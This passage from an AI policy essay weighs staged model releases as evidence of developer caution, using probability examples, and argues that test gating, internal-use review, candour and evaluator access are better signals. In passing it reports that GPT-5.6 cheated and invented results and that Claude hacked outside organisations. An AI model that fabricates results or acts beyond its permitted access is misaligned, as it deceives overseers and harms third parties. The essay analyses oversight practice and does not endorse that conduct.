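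Now suppose governments start asking developers to stage their releases, and careless developers do so 60% of the time. There are then 75 staged releases, 45 of them from careful developers, so the chance that a staged release came from a careful developer falls to 60%. The careful developers behave as before, but a staged release is now much weaker evidence of care.

| How often careless developers stage | Chance of being careful after a staged release | Chance of being careful after an immediate broad release |
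| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, an immediate release is still fairly strong evidence of carelessness, even though a staged release proves little, because it is unusual for a developer to ignore both the danger and the government's request. This holds only for models that could be dangerous, since a careful company would have no reason to stage the release of a harmless model.

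Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview belongs nearer the top row than any later hold, because the company acted before the government had started asking. The suspicions about publicity and computing power lower its place somewhat. GPT-5.6 belongs near the bottom row, since OpenAI had little choice. Argon is probably in between, but the federal rules are secret, so its exact place is impossible to determine.

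It would also be wrong to raise the estimate again each time a developer stages a release, because two staged launches that result from the same government policy are hardly more informative than one.

Rarer acts can be stronger evidence of how careful a developer is. Suppose that 30% of careful developers at some point cancel a planned launch because of a safety test, and only 5% of careless ones do. A cancellation would then raise the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 86%, slightly higher than staging raises it in the best case. Never having cancelled a launch would lower it only to 42%, because most careful developers wouldn't have needed to cancel one.

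Congress may soon make staging even less informative. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a proposed law, the MONITOR Act, that would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, in effect formalising the Trump administration's current practice. If it passed, every law-abiding developer would have to wait. That could make releases safer, but the public could not infer from a delay which developers would have waited without the law.

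### Better signs than pace

The most informative question about a release is whether a bad test result could have stopped it. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests. But the Future of Life Institute urged the company to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results. As long as leaders have that power, a good decision depends on who is in charge and what they want at the time. At xAI, the panel found no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a release decision.

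How a developer manages its own staff's use of a model shows more about its safety practice than how long customers wait for release. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the worst problems, but it took place before wide internal use. The panel asked OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand "rather than after". But Calvin pointed out that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a weaker document that supplements its main policy, contains nothing binding on internal use.

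Candour about failures is also hard to fake for long. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its biology safeguards, and OpenAI published evidence that GPT-5.6 cheated and invented results. Both disclosures gave critics material that the companies could have withheld. Anthropic's record is uneven, though. According to Calvin, the company told Congress that the incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better.

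The terms outside evaluators work under may be the best sign, because evaluators can check the other signs. They need enough time, access to internal models as well as those about to be released, and the right to publish unwelcome conclusions. By these standards, Anthropic's arrangement with METR in October was a large improvement on the ten unpaid days for Mythos 5.1, despite the redactions.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. After that, hiring an auditor will no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but readers will still be able to judge them by what their auditors are allowed to see and publish.
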